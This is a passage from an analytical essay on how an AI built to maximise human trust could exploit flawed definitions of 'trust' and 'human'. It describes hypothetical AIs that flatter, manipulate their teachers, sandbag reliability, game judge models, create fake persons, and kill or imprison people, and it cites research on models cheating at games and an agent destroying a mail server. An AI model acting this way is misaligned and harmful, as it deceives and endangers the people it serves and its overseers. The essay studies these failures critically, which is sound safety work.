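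The reply is short and contains no new experiment. *PNAS* rejected it in May 2026, and it was then self-published. One author works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Still, the reply's distinction seems right, and it means that Westwood showed what a program can do when given a survey, not how many fake people are in real surveys. The reply is less reassuring about a trust-maximiser, which could spend ten years building credible histories for its accounts.

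Rothschild and colleagues also distinguish fully automatic respondents from real people who use AI to help them answer. The second group may be harder to deal with. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Suppose someone asks a trust-maximiser to help fill in a survey about how much she trusts it. She is a real, clear-minded adult and may approve every word, but the AI has written the answers that will be used to measure her trust in it.

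### Proof of personhood

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential as a remedy. It lets people prove to a website that they are human without revealing anything else about themselves. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even if they work together.

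This scheme would suit a trust survey quite well. Each person could answer once, and people could admit that they distrusted the AI without the AI identifying them. The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography, as was the case in 2024. An issuer might therefore require people to appear in person or show a physical document.

A trust-maximiser might eventually manage both, but it may not need to, because it could pay real people to collect credentials and hand them over. A credential proves that a person once obtained it, but it is weaker evidence that the same person is answering now. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single issuer has too much power. This is sensible for ordinary websites, but if a trust survey accepted credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to answer five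 times, and the privacy protections would make this hard to detect.

The scheme also takes the definition of "human" for granted. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and deliberately take no position on whether an AI could be a person in some other sense. They suggest that a state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, which brings back the problem of people the state doesn't recognise. They say designers would have to ensure equal access and check the power of issuers, among other things.

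The best-known attempt to build something like this is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its Orb device photographs people's faces and irises to confirm that each is a unique human. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* that World made its ID available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026, so that people on video calls can show they aren't deepfakes. The system compares the Orb's picture with a selfie and with the video, and displays a "Human" badge. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. The badge is therefore better evidence of who was on the call at the time of the check than of who is there three weeks later.

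World has also had trouble getting people to join freely. It offered them its own cryptocurrency, and Torpey lists the decisions against it. Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the payments had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator concluded that the payments amounted to "undue influence". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected to excessive collection of images rather than to the payments, and ordered World to stop scanning. A trust score that counts only free and informed adults could hardly rely on a register that people had joined under undue influence.

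*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's newer tools for banks include checks on AI agents as well as people. As more people let agents act for them, designers will have to decide whether an agent following a trust-maximiser's advice counts as trust from its owner, who may not know the advice exists.

### Totals and averages

Even if all these problems were solved and the AI knew exactly how much each person trusted it, it would still need a rule for combining the numbers. For example, we can compare two alternative changes to a group of three people whose trust is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

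| Group | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The original three people | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Without the person at 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| With ten more people at 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.35 |

An AI that maximises average trust would score higher if the third person disappeared and the ten new people were never born. Maximising total trust reverses both incentives. Kirchner and von Wendt chose the total.

Philosophers have long argued about the same choice in *population ethics*, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the *total view*, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Similarly, ten billion people who each trust the AI at 0.8 yield 8 billion units of trust,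 but a trillion people at 0.01 yield 10 billion, so an AI that maximises total trust would choose the trillion people who hardly trust it.

On the *average view*, the best outcome has the highest well-being per person. This avoids Parfit's conclusion, but implies that it can be bad to create someone with a very good life if everyone else's is slightly better. If the average covers only people who are alive, the view also implies that killing unhappy people improves the world. Defenders can reply that the average should cover everyone who ever lives, so that killing people doesn't remove them from it.

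A person's well-being can be negative, so a believer in the total view has a reason not to create miserable people. But trust measured from 0 to 1 can't be negative, so every extra person who scores above 0 raises the total. This depends on where the designers put the zero. If they measured the same attitudes from −1 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust), the three people would score 0.8, 0 and −0.8. The total would then be 0, and removing the third person would raise it to 0.8. Each of the ten extra people would score −0.4, so adding them would lower the total by 4. Relabelling the scale wouldn't change anyone's trust, but it would turn an AI that protects sceptics into one that tries to get rid of them.

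Even when trust scores can't fall below zero, maximising their total protects sceptics only weakly. If food, land or energy limits how many people can live, someone who scores 0.1 uses resources that could support someone who scores 0.9 and so raise the total.

Neither the sum nor the average reflects how trust is distributed. One reader of *Trust-maximizing AGI* worried that the AI would split humanity into camps that saw it as beneficial and camps that saw it as hostile. Von Wendt answered that this would go against the goal of maximising the trust of all humans. But such a split may still give a higher sum. If 60 people out of 100 trust the AI completely (a score of 1) and 40 are terrified of it (a score of 0), the total is 60. If everyone trusted it at 0.55, the total would be 55. The average ranks the two cases the same way.

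The reader added that some goods, such as social status, are relative, so one group can gain them only if another loses. No AI could then satisfy everybody. Von Wendt thought people could accept this if they considered the rules fair, just as football players want opposite results but mostly trust the referee. He may be right, but the AI would treat both groups fairly only if that produced more trust than favouring the larger one.

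The designers could instead tell the AI to maximise the trust of whoever trusts it least. This would stop it from disregarding the 40 people, but its score would then depend entirely on the least trusting person. If the AI could not win that person's trust, their death would raise its score more than anyone else's would.

### The dead

All of these rules need some way of dealing with death. If an average leaves out the dead, the AI can score a perfect 1 even when everyone has died except one person who trusts it completely.

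When nobody is left, the average is 0/0. The reader who worried that an AI might kill everyone before they could lose trust in it noticed that no single value for 0/0 is safe in every case. If the AI tries to maximise the share of people who follow its advice, the programmer should set 0/0 to 0, because setting it to 1 would give extinction a perfect score. But if the AI tries to minimise the share who refuse its advice, a perfect score is 0, so the safe value is 1. A programmer who used one convention throughout the code would therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

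A score could also work like the ratings on a review site, where a customer's five stars remain after the customer has died. The AI would then gain nothing by killing people who distrusted it, but it could protect a good rating by killing people who trusted it before they changed their minds. If the score were the sum of ratings from everyone who had ever lived, the AI would also benefit if people died and were replaced sooner. A population of constant size whose members live for 40 years leaves twice as many ratings per century as one whose members live for 80. The reader also mentioned this danger as an unintended result of including the dead.

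The safest simple rule seems to be to keep the dead in the average and count their trust as zero. In the example, removing the person at 0.1 would then lower the average from 0.50 to 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and killing everyone would lower it to 0. This works best with a fixed list of people, because the average and the total then always rank outcomes the same way. If the list included future generations, the dead would soon outnumber the living, and the AI would again have to decide how much to value new births.

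### People who do not exist yet

Kirchner and von Wendt gave an example of how counting future people's trust can go wrong. An AI might imprison everyone alive, to stop them destroying themselves in wars, until it had found a way to colonise other planets. The prisoners would hate this, but later generations might consider the decision far-sighted and be grateful for it, so even an honest trust-maximiser could choose it.

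Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the discount rate $r$. Suppose there are 8 billion people with an average trust of 0.6, and that imprisonment lowers this to 0.1 for 100 years. The AI loses 4 billion units of trust a year. Suppose also that afterwards there are permanently 80 billion more people than there would otherwise have been, each with a trust of 0.6, which gains 48 billion units a year. Adding up both sides with discounting, the AI imprisons everyone if

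$$48e^{-100r}>4\left(1-e^{-100r}\right),\qquad\text{that is, if } r<\frac{\ln 13}{100}\approx 0.026.$$

An AI with no discounting would recover its losses within nine years of opening the prisons, while one that discounted at 5% a year would leave people free. But if the colonies added 8 trillion people instead of 80 billion, the rate needed to keep people free would rise to about 7%, and the AI with the 5% rate would build the prisons. Discounting, which Kirchner and von Wendt suggested as the solution, does help, but a rate that protects living people from one plan may be too low to protect them from a bigger one. Designers can't simply choose a very high rate to be safe, because an AI that discounts the future heavily has more reason to deceive people.

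An AI that maximised the average in each year would have less reason to imprison people, because the number of colonists would not affect its objective. It would imprison people only if this made later generations more trusting. If imprisonment raised their average trust from 0.6 to 0.9, the AI would do it only at a discount rate below about 0.5%. But it could prevent wars more easily by keeping one person who trusts it completely and nobody else.

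## Learning the definitions from people

So far the designers have had to write down what "trust" and "human" mean, and an AI could exploit every definition. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, explains why such definitions are hard to write. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness can't simply use the word, because programming languages have no such term built in. If the programmer defines happiness as a kind of enjoyment, they must then define enjoyment.

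The alternative is *value learning*, in which the AI infers what people want from evidence such as examples, conversations and behaviour, so the designers don't need to state the definition. With this approach, an AI built to maximise human trust would have to work out which attitudes its designers would count as trust and whom they would count as human.

### Pointing at examples

An *extensional definition* gives examples of a concept instead of stating conditions for it, as parents do when they teach a child the word "dog". *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition*, a LessWrong essay from 2017, applies this method to personhood. Designers can use it to teach an AI a concept they recognise but can't define, and can add new kinds of example after switching the AI on. But no set of examples is ever complete, so the AI needs an endless supply of new ones to learn from.

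The essay proposes letting those who already count as persons help decide who else does. The designers start the AI off with a rough detector, such as a program that recognises human faces, or with one particular person whom it can ask. They also build in the assumption that persons are better than chance at recognising other persons. In the *reflexive* step, the AI asks everyone it has recognised so far whether a newcomer is a person, and counts the newcomer as one if most of them say yes. Over time the category could grow to include aliens or brain emulations. The essay concedes that people have been embarrassingly slow to accept that all humans are persons, but it identifies no other method that is flexible enough.

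It also describes two ways in which the method could fail. People disagree about who counts, so the AI may prefer an answer that produces no disagreement, such as a small cult whose members firmly believe that only they are real people. To see why, let $F(S)$ be everything that most members of a group $S$ regard as a person. The AI is looking for a group with

$$F(S)=S,$$

meaning one that agrees about its own membership. Humanity as a whole may be such a group, but so is the cult, and the equation doesn't favour the larger one. The other failure is deliberate. Someone could write a great many simple programs that agree with him and convince the AI that they are persons, after which they could outvote everyone else.

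In the essay, an outsider does the hacking, but a trust-maximiser would have its own motive to do it. It would gain by settling on a cult of its admirers if its score were average trust, or by writing the programs itself if its score were total trust.

Designers could teach "trust" by example too. They might count a patient's reliance on her doctor after years of good care as trust, but not an investor's belief in a fraudster. But examples don't settle new cases. If $n$ new cases have no label, there are $2^n$ ways of labelling them that fit all the examples, which is over a million for just 20 cases. The AI has to favour some of these over others, and they may not be the ones the designers would favour.

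Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then use the result as the machines' basic emotional value. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* (2008) that smiles are good evidence of happiness in ordinary examples, but an AI that could manufacture them might cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces.

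In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses a toy problem with smiling faces. Suppose every smiling face in the training pictures has the word "happy" written on it, and every sad face has the word "sad". A program could learn to read either the face or the word, and the difference would appear only when it was given a smiling face marked "sad". Armstrong says a concept sometimes has one clear extension to new situations and sometimes several.

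Several definitions of trust probably fit the everyday examples, in which people who trust someone often also like them, rely on them and have decent evidence about them. An AI with better drugs or better flattery can produce some of these without the others. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give a human parallel, a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person didn't have to choose between Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia until the country broke up, and his earlier behaviour might not have revealed what he would choose. A superintelligent AI would force many more choices like this because, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out, it will have options that our concepts fit awkwardly at best.

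### Using the AI's own models of people

Armstrong proposed another source of definitions in a 2015 essay, "Models as definitions". A capable AI has to predict what people will do and say, so it will develop good models of them anyway, and designers could use one of these models as the definition. In his introductory example, an AI can discuss football with fans, train a winning team and program a good computer version of the game, so its model must contain most of what matters about football, including things nobody would think to list.

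An AI whose only aim is accurate prediction would build a model to define "human". The designers would then switch that AI off and use the model as part of a second AI's goal. This separation is sensible because the first AI gains nothing by distorting the definition.

John Wentworth made a related argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). In his view, any model that predicts the world well enough must contain a model of human values, because it has to predict people, and the main problem is finding the model of values inside it.

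Armstrong's method mostly excludes strange cases, because the model predicts them badly. That would rule out a dish of nerve cells wired to a button. But it might also rule out future people unlike anyone alive today, which would give the AI a reason to prevent people from changing. Armstrong recognised this, and also worried that a model might be too general or too specific. One of his remedies was to build many models and treat something as human if any of them classifies it as human.

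Wrongly counting a few things as human would mostly waste resources if the AI's goal were to look after humans, but it could give an AI that adds up trust its best opportunity to increase the total. If even one model in 50 counted a simple chatbot as human, the AI could mass-produce chatbots that trusted it.

Learning the definition of "trust" from people could fail even if the resulting model were perfect. People correctly say that a fraudster's victim trusted him, so an accurate model of the word would include misplaced trust, which was the flaw in the original goal. The designers would need to model something narrower, such as the trust people would still have if they knew everything relevant, and there is much less evidence about that than about how people use the word.

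### An AI that is unsure of its goal

An AI could remain uncertain about its objective while it acts, instead of learning a definition and then treating it as correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how this could work. The paper starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. It points out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt this reward as its own. If people want coffee in the morning, the robot should aim for them to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

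In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. She knows its value, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both get the same reward, which depends on $\theta$, so the robot can do well only by giving her what she wants. It treats her behaviour as evidence about $\theta$, which gives her a reason to teach it.

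Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she worked alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this and assumed she was choosing as if alone would estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands she is teaching it will make 50 of each, worth 50.

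For a trust-maximiser, $\theta$ would describe what the designers mean by "trust" and "human". Uncertainty can improve its behaviour even before it has learned much. In the invented table of strategies given earlier, honest help scored 0.7 for stated trust and 0.5 for warranted trust, while flattery scored 0.8 and 0.1. Let $p$ be the probability that the designers mean warranted trust, and suppose that otherwise they mean stated trust. The AI prefers honest help if

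$$0.5p+0.7(1-p)>0.1p+0.8(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, if } p>0.2.$$

So it will choose honesty even if it thinks the designers probably mean stated trust.

Uncertainty about "human" gives much less protection, because the goal adds up trust across people. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that simulated people don't count. It could create a trillion simulated people who trust it completely by using up everything that 8 billion real people need to live. The expected total is 1% of a trillion, or 10 billion, while the real people could add at most 8 billion. The AI would do it, even though it thought this was almost certainly a mistake. Asking people first would prevent this only if their answer brought the probability that simulated people count below 0.8%.

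Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a related dispute. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the cooperative game, and his research centre at Berkeley hope that an AI unsure of people's preferences will let them correct it. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the AI will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, but learning the answer wouldn't make it reconsider the paperclips.

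The cooperative game also assumes that $\theta$ never changes and that the human knows its value. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, calls this an "assume true" approach because it assumes people have access to their true reward function. This is doubtful for trust, which von Wendt called a fuzzy concept. Designers can't teach an AI whether trust still counts after amnesia if they haven't decided. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally and made the game much easier to solve, but their method still requires the human to have full information.

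People may also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling those beliefs to interpret the feedback better. In the ticket-booking experiment, for example, an AI that accounted for the users' false belief could infer that they wanted a ticket rather than a comforting lie. This would be an improvement, but it requires an accurate model of what people believe, which a trust-maximiser could also use to find out which of its lies they had failed to notice.

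### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI may learn a concept correctly and then lose it when its understanding of the world improves. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* is the set of objects and states in an agent's model of the world. For example, an AI's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

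De Blanc partly solves this problem by translating the goal from the old model to the new one. His method maps the states of one model to those of the other so that their predictions about what each action does and what the agent will sense match as closely as possible. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five locations. The method matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The new middle location matches the old second and third locations with a probability of about one half each.

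This ambiguity doesn't matter here, because the goal concerns an end of the corridor. But if the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same mapping would give full value to the fourth of the five and about half value to the middle one, even though the original goal didn't give half value to any location.

Something similar could happen to "trust" and "human". An AI might begin by modelling each person as a single agent with one attitude towards it. Later it might model a person as many brain processes, some predicting that the AI will behave well and others preparing the body to run away. It would then need a rule for what counts as that person's trust. An AI maximising total value could also make as many things halfway to being human as possible, if its translation of "human" gave them half value.

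De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the AI's own inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. For a trust-maximiser, this would mean maximising the number on a trust meter. The goal would keep its meaning, but the AI would have a reason to tamper with the meter. One advantage of extensional definitions is that the examples can stay the same whatever theory the AI adopts, though the AI would still have to work out again what they have in common.

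### Teachers whom the AI can influence

Value learning depends on people to teach the AI, but the AI may be able to change those people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where $\theta$ stands for a person's whole state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, the AI's total over $H$ steps is

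$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2),$$

so it will convert him whenever there are more than two steps. At the end, Bob is sincerely satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the AI should serve. All of them either risk encouraging bad influence or are so cautious that the AI often has to do nothing. If only Bob's initial opinion counts, the AI will keep following it even if he changes his mind. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories after he lost interest. If only his final opinion counts, the AI can do anything to him that he ends up approving of. A rule that forbids any influence on his opinions would also stop the AI from teaching him anything useful. Another rule allows only behaviour that every version of Bob considers at least as good as having no AI, but in this example the two versions disagree so much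 that the AI can't do anything.

The problem is especially serious when the AI is learning about people's trust in it. A cooking robot could learn a family's tastes without trying to change them. But trust is a state of mind, so a trust-maximiser can't raise its score without influencing the people who teach it. Banning all influence would stop it from doing its job. The designers could permit only legitimate influence, but they would then need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is one of the things they had hoped the AI would learn from people.

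People's trust in an AI also affects how well they teach it what "trust" means. Those who distrust it are likely to check its conclusions and object to bad ones, while those who trust it completely may accept whatever it suggests. Each gain in trust can therefore raise the AI's score and make people less likely to correct how it calculates that score. For example, if an AI asked people whether the warm feeling they get from a flattering chatbot counts as trust, it would score highest by asking those it had already flattered, because they may be more likely to say yes.

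Designers could reduce this incentive by fixing the definition of trust on the first day and letting only the level of trust change after that. The AI would then gain nothing by changing what people meant by the word. This seems better than leaving the definition open to influence, but it would make the first day's mistakes permanent.

Planning further ahead would discourage an AI from using tricks such as clickbait, which later lose it users' trust. But, as with flattery, it would also give the AI more time to change the people who judge it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences to serve when preferences change. But few people who help a friend have the power to remake the friend's personality, or are scored in a way that rewards them for doing so.

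### Whether language models already supply the definitions

Language models have made one part of this problem look much easier. In December 2022, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* still argued that getting machines to grasp the intent behind instructions required understanding intelligence itself. Today's models usually grasp that intent. *Alignment is proven tractable* gives an example in which a child asks where to find the farm their dog went to, and a language model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

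A language model might be able to supply the missing definitions of "trust" and "human". Matthew Barnett discussed this possibility in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after the release of GPT-4. He distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or stay silent, from a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. The designers of a trust-maximiser could try to use a language model as such a function by describing each case to it and asking whether a clear-minded human adult had warranted trust in the AI.

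Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the problem of loading values into a machine no longer arises in its classical form. Models absorb values from human writing, and developers then refine them with feedback. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* likewise describes current AIs as "really nice and somewhat naive" and tentatively argues that they are basically coming to do what people intend.

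The main reply is that a system can know what people mean without pursuing it, just as a good fraudster knows exactly what his victims mean by "trust". In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against inferring that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might have understood morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way.

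Experiments have found gaps between what models know or say and what they do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, with possible responses written to express different values, such as security or benevolence. Given the name of a value, four models picked the matching response 88.7% of the time on average. But across ten models, the values a model endorsed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those it favoured when choosing freely. People weren't much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.41 among 47 participants. This is evidence that what models say about their values is a poor guide to their choices, but not that the models have hidden motives.

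Huang and colleagues also found that all ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices matched the people's average choices almost perfectly. If the same pattern holds for the meanings of words, a language model might describe very well what the average person means by "trust" while misrepresenting many individuals, and asking ten models would be little better than asking one.

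Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's behaviour match its stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote often failed to match their stated values, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

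*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether understanding rules is enough to make a model follow them. In some of its tests, models acknowledged a game's rules in their reasoning, explicitly dismissed legitimate alternatives, and then cheated. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Explaining the rules better would probably not have helped, because the models already understood them.

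A system's understanding can still fail when it acts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to keep a secret by destroying its own mail server, but did not account for its owner losing the use of the server too. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to measure the gap between what a user asks for and what an AI does. This makes it hard to tell how quickly the problem is shrinking.

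The optimists' case is strongest for assistants that learn from human writing and feedback. Cosmos Institute contrasts these with an older idea of advanced AI, in which developers give a system a specified objective and a learned model of the world. A trust-maximiser is much closer to the older idea. Its developers might start with a model that understood trust and behaved well, but they would then train it to maximise a single score. After that training, the model might no longer behave well, even if it still understood trust.

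Using a second language model to judge what counts as trust would help with ordinary cases, and designers could retrain the judge whenever they found a mistake. But its verdict would still be a proxy for trust, and the trust-maximiser would gain by finding mistakes before the designers did. If the judge wrongly accepted one in a million strange cases as warranted trust, ordinary users would rarely encounter these errors, but an AI that could invent billions of strange cases and test them on a copy of the judge would find thousands.

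## Changing the target

A trust-maximiser would look for mistakes in a learned definition of trust just as it would in a written one, so designers might do better to change what it maximises. Von Wendt set three conditions for a beneficial version, which were a definition that excludes fake trust, a sensible way of combining the different kinds of trust, and a limit on over-optimisation. Several proposals from other researchers might meet at least one of these conditions.

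An AI that meets one condition can still fail the others. For example, an AI that gained only genuine trust could still imprison everyone alive to win the gratitude of later generations.

### Rewarding only warranted trust

The obvious fix is to give the AI credit only for warranted trust, meaning trust caused by its trustworthiness. It would then get no credit for trust it gained through bribes or a polished interface.

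Somebody would have to measure trustworthiness, which is a large job. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that designers could take their contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Jacovi and colleagues list the guidelines' seven requirements, such as transparency and accountability, and divide them into 25 factors. For three of these factors, including "fallback plan and general safety", they could name neither a standard document that reports on the factor nor a method for analysing it. The designers would also have to decide how to weigh privacy against accuracy, which is another form of von Wendt's problem of combining kinds of trust.

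The interventionist test avoids some of this work, because it only compares people's trust in a good version of the AI with their trust in a handicapped one. But if the difference between the two became the reward, the AI could increase it by behaving as badly as possible whenever engineers handicapped it. Suppose people's trust is 70 out of 100 when the AI works well and 50 when it makes more mistakes than usual, a difference of 20. If the handicapped version also insults everyone, their trust in it might fall to 5, which would raise the difference to 65 without making the AI any more trustworthy in normal use.

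### Rewarding calibrated trust

Another option is to reward *calibrated* trust, whose level matches how reliable the system is. Let $T$ be a person's trust and $\rho$ the share of questions the AI answers correctly, both between 0 and 1. The designers could penalise the squared gap

$$(T-\rho)^2.$$

Penalising the gap between trust and reliability removes the incentive to make people trust the AI as much as possible. If trust is 0.9 and reliability is 0.6, the AI can reduce the penalty by becoming more reliable or by warning people about its mistakes. But if trust is 0.6 and reliability is 0.9, it can reduce the penalty by giving more wrong answers, and an AI that is always wrong and that nobody trusts receives no penalty.

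Adding a reward for reliability helps only if the penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose the AI maximises $\rho-\lambda(T-\rho)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. While trust stays at $T$, the best level of reliability is

$$\rho=T+\frac{1}{2\lambda},$$

or the highest level the AI can reach, if that is lower. With $T=0.6$ and $\lambda=5$, an AI capable of 0.9 would hold itself back to 0.7. It would do its best only if $\lambda$ were below about 1.7.

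A better formula might be the smaller of $T$ and $\rho$. The AI would then never gain by getting worse, and it would gain nothing from raising trust above its reliability. But an AI with a reliability of 0.9 could still use flattery to raise trust from 0.6 to 0.9, and trust would then match reliability for the wrong reason.

An average can also hide large errors. If an AI answers 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and people ask equally many of each, someone whose trust is 0.7 on every question looks perfectly calibrated on average but trusts it far too much on the hard questions. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness should mean being able to tell *when* it is correct. They point out that even a model that does no better than chance overall can be useful if an explanation shows which cases it tends to get right.

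Some experiments have tried to help people with this directly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people each solve 30 problems with an AI assistant. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the assistant's advice and stated confidence, and could then switch. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The analysis covered cases where the person and the assistant initially disagreed.

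Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant explain, when trust was below 5, why its answer might be right and, when trust was above 8, why it might be wrong. In a version with a real language model and 60 laypeople, these explanations raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of low or high trust. Acceptance of wrong advice at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and rejection of correct advice at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Always giving the supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

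They also tested two kinds of delay. Making overconfident users wait ten seconds before deciding reduced their over-reliance. Showing distrustful users the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, while the assistant did no extra thinking, didn't help.

These results are useful, but the groups were small (20 doctors or 30 laypeople per condition), and everyone learned the right answer after each question. The assistant responded to whether trust was high or low, not to whether it was justified, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest calibration as a next step. The assistant also relied on people repeatedly reporting their trust. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, the best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the reported ratings. They warn that others could use such estimates to manipulate people. A trust-maximiser could use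 them to detect when someone's trust was high enough for it to safely leave out the reasons it might be wrong.

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried showing people what was happening inside a chatbot. They measured patterns of internal activity associated with six traits, including sycophancy, empathy and toxicity, and a chart next to the conversation showed how strongly each pattern was active. They found each pattern by comparing the model's average activity when it expressed the trait with its average activity when it expressed the opposite.

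The 246 participants rated a chatbot's traits after reading its instructions and again after talking to it for ten minutes. In the first session, everyone did this without a chart. In the second, some again had no chart, others had a fixed one, and others had one that changed after every message. Having a chart of either kind brought people's final ratings about 0.36 standard deviations closer to the internal measurements, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32.

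People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, and their trust in it rose by 0.27 points on a 7-point scale, though they were no better at judging it. People with a chart showed no such increase. An AI that maximised trust would therefore have a reason to hide the chart.

However, the study treats the internal measurements as the correct answer, and the chart displays those same measurements. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The study counts this as a large error because the internal empathy score was negative throughout, even though the replies read as supportive. It isn't clear whether the participant or the score was wrong. If developers trained a model to produce a reassuring chart, it might learn to change the measured activity without changing its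 behaviour.

### Adding "while always being honest"

Kirchner and von Wendt hoped that honesty would turn out to be the best strategy. Designers could instead require it by telling the AI to maximise trust while always being honest, even when a lie would gain more trust.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that such a rule might demand. An AI is *honest* if it states only what it believes, and *truthful* if it states only what is true. For any statement $S$,

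$$\text{honest: states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S),\qquad\text{truthful: states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S).$$

Honesty in this sense has a serious loophole. An AI that would benefit from saying something false can remain honest by coming to believe it, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A trust-maximiser would benefit from believing that all its users were wise and its own record was excellent. It is also hard to tell what an AI believes, particularly if it consists of many connected systems. A company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who believes what they say, and a network of AIs could do the same.

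Evans and colleagues therefore prefer truthfulness, which people can check by comparing statements with the world. Since no system can be right about everything, they propose a ban on *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI could feasibly have recognised as such. Somebody has to judge which statements count as negligent, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the judges. A trust-maximiser would also have reasons to try to capture them.

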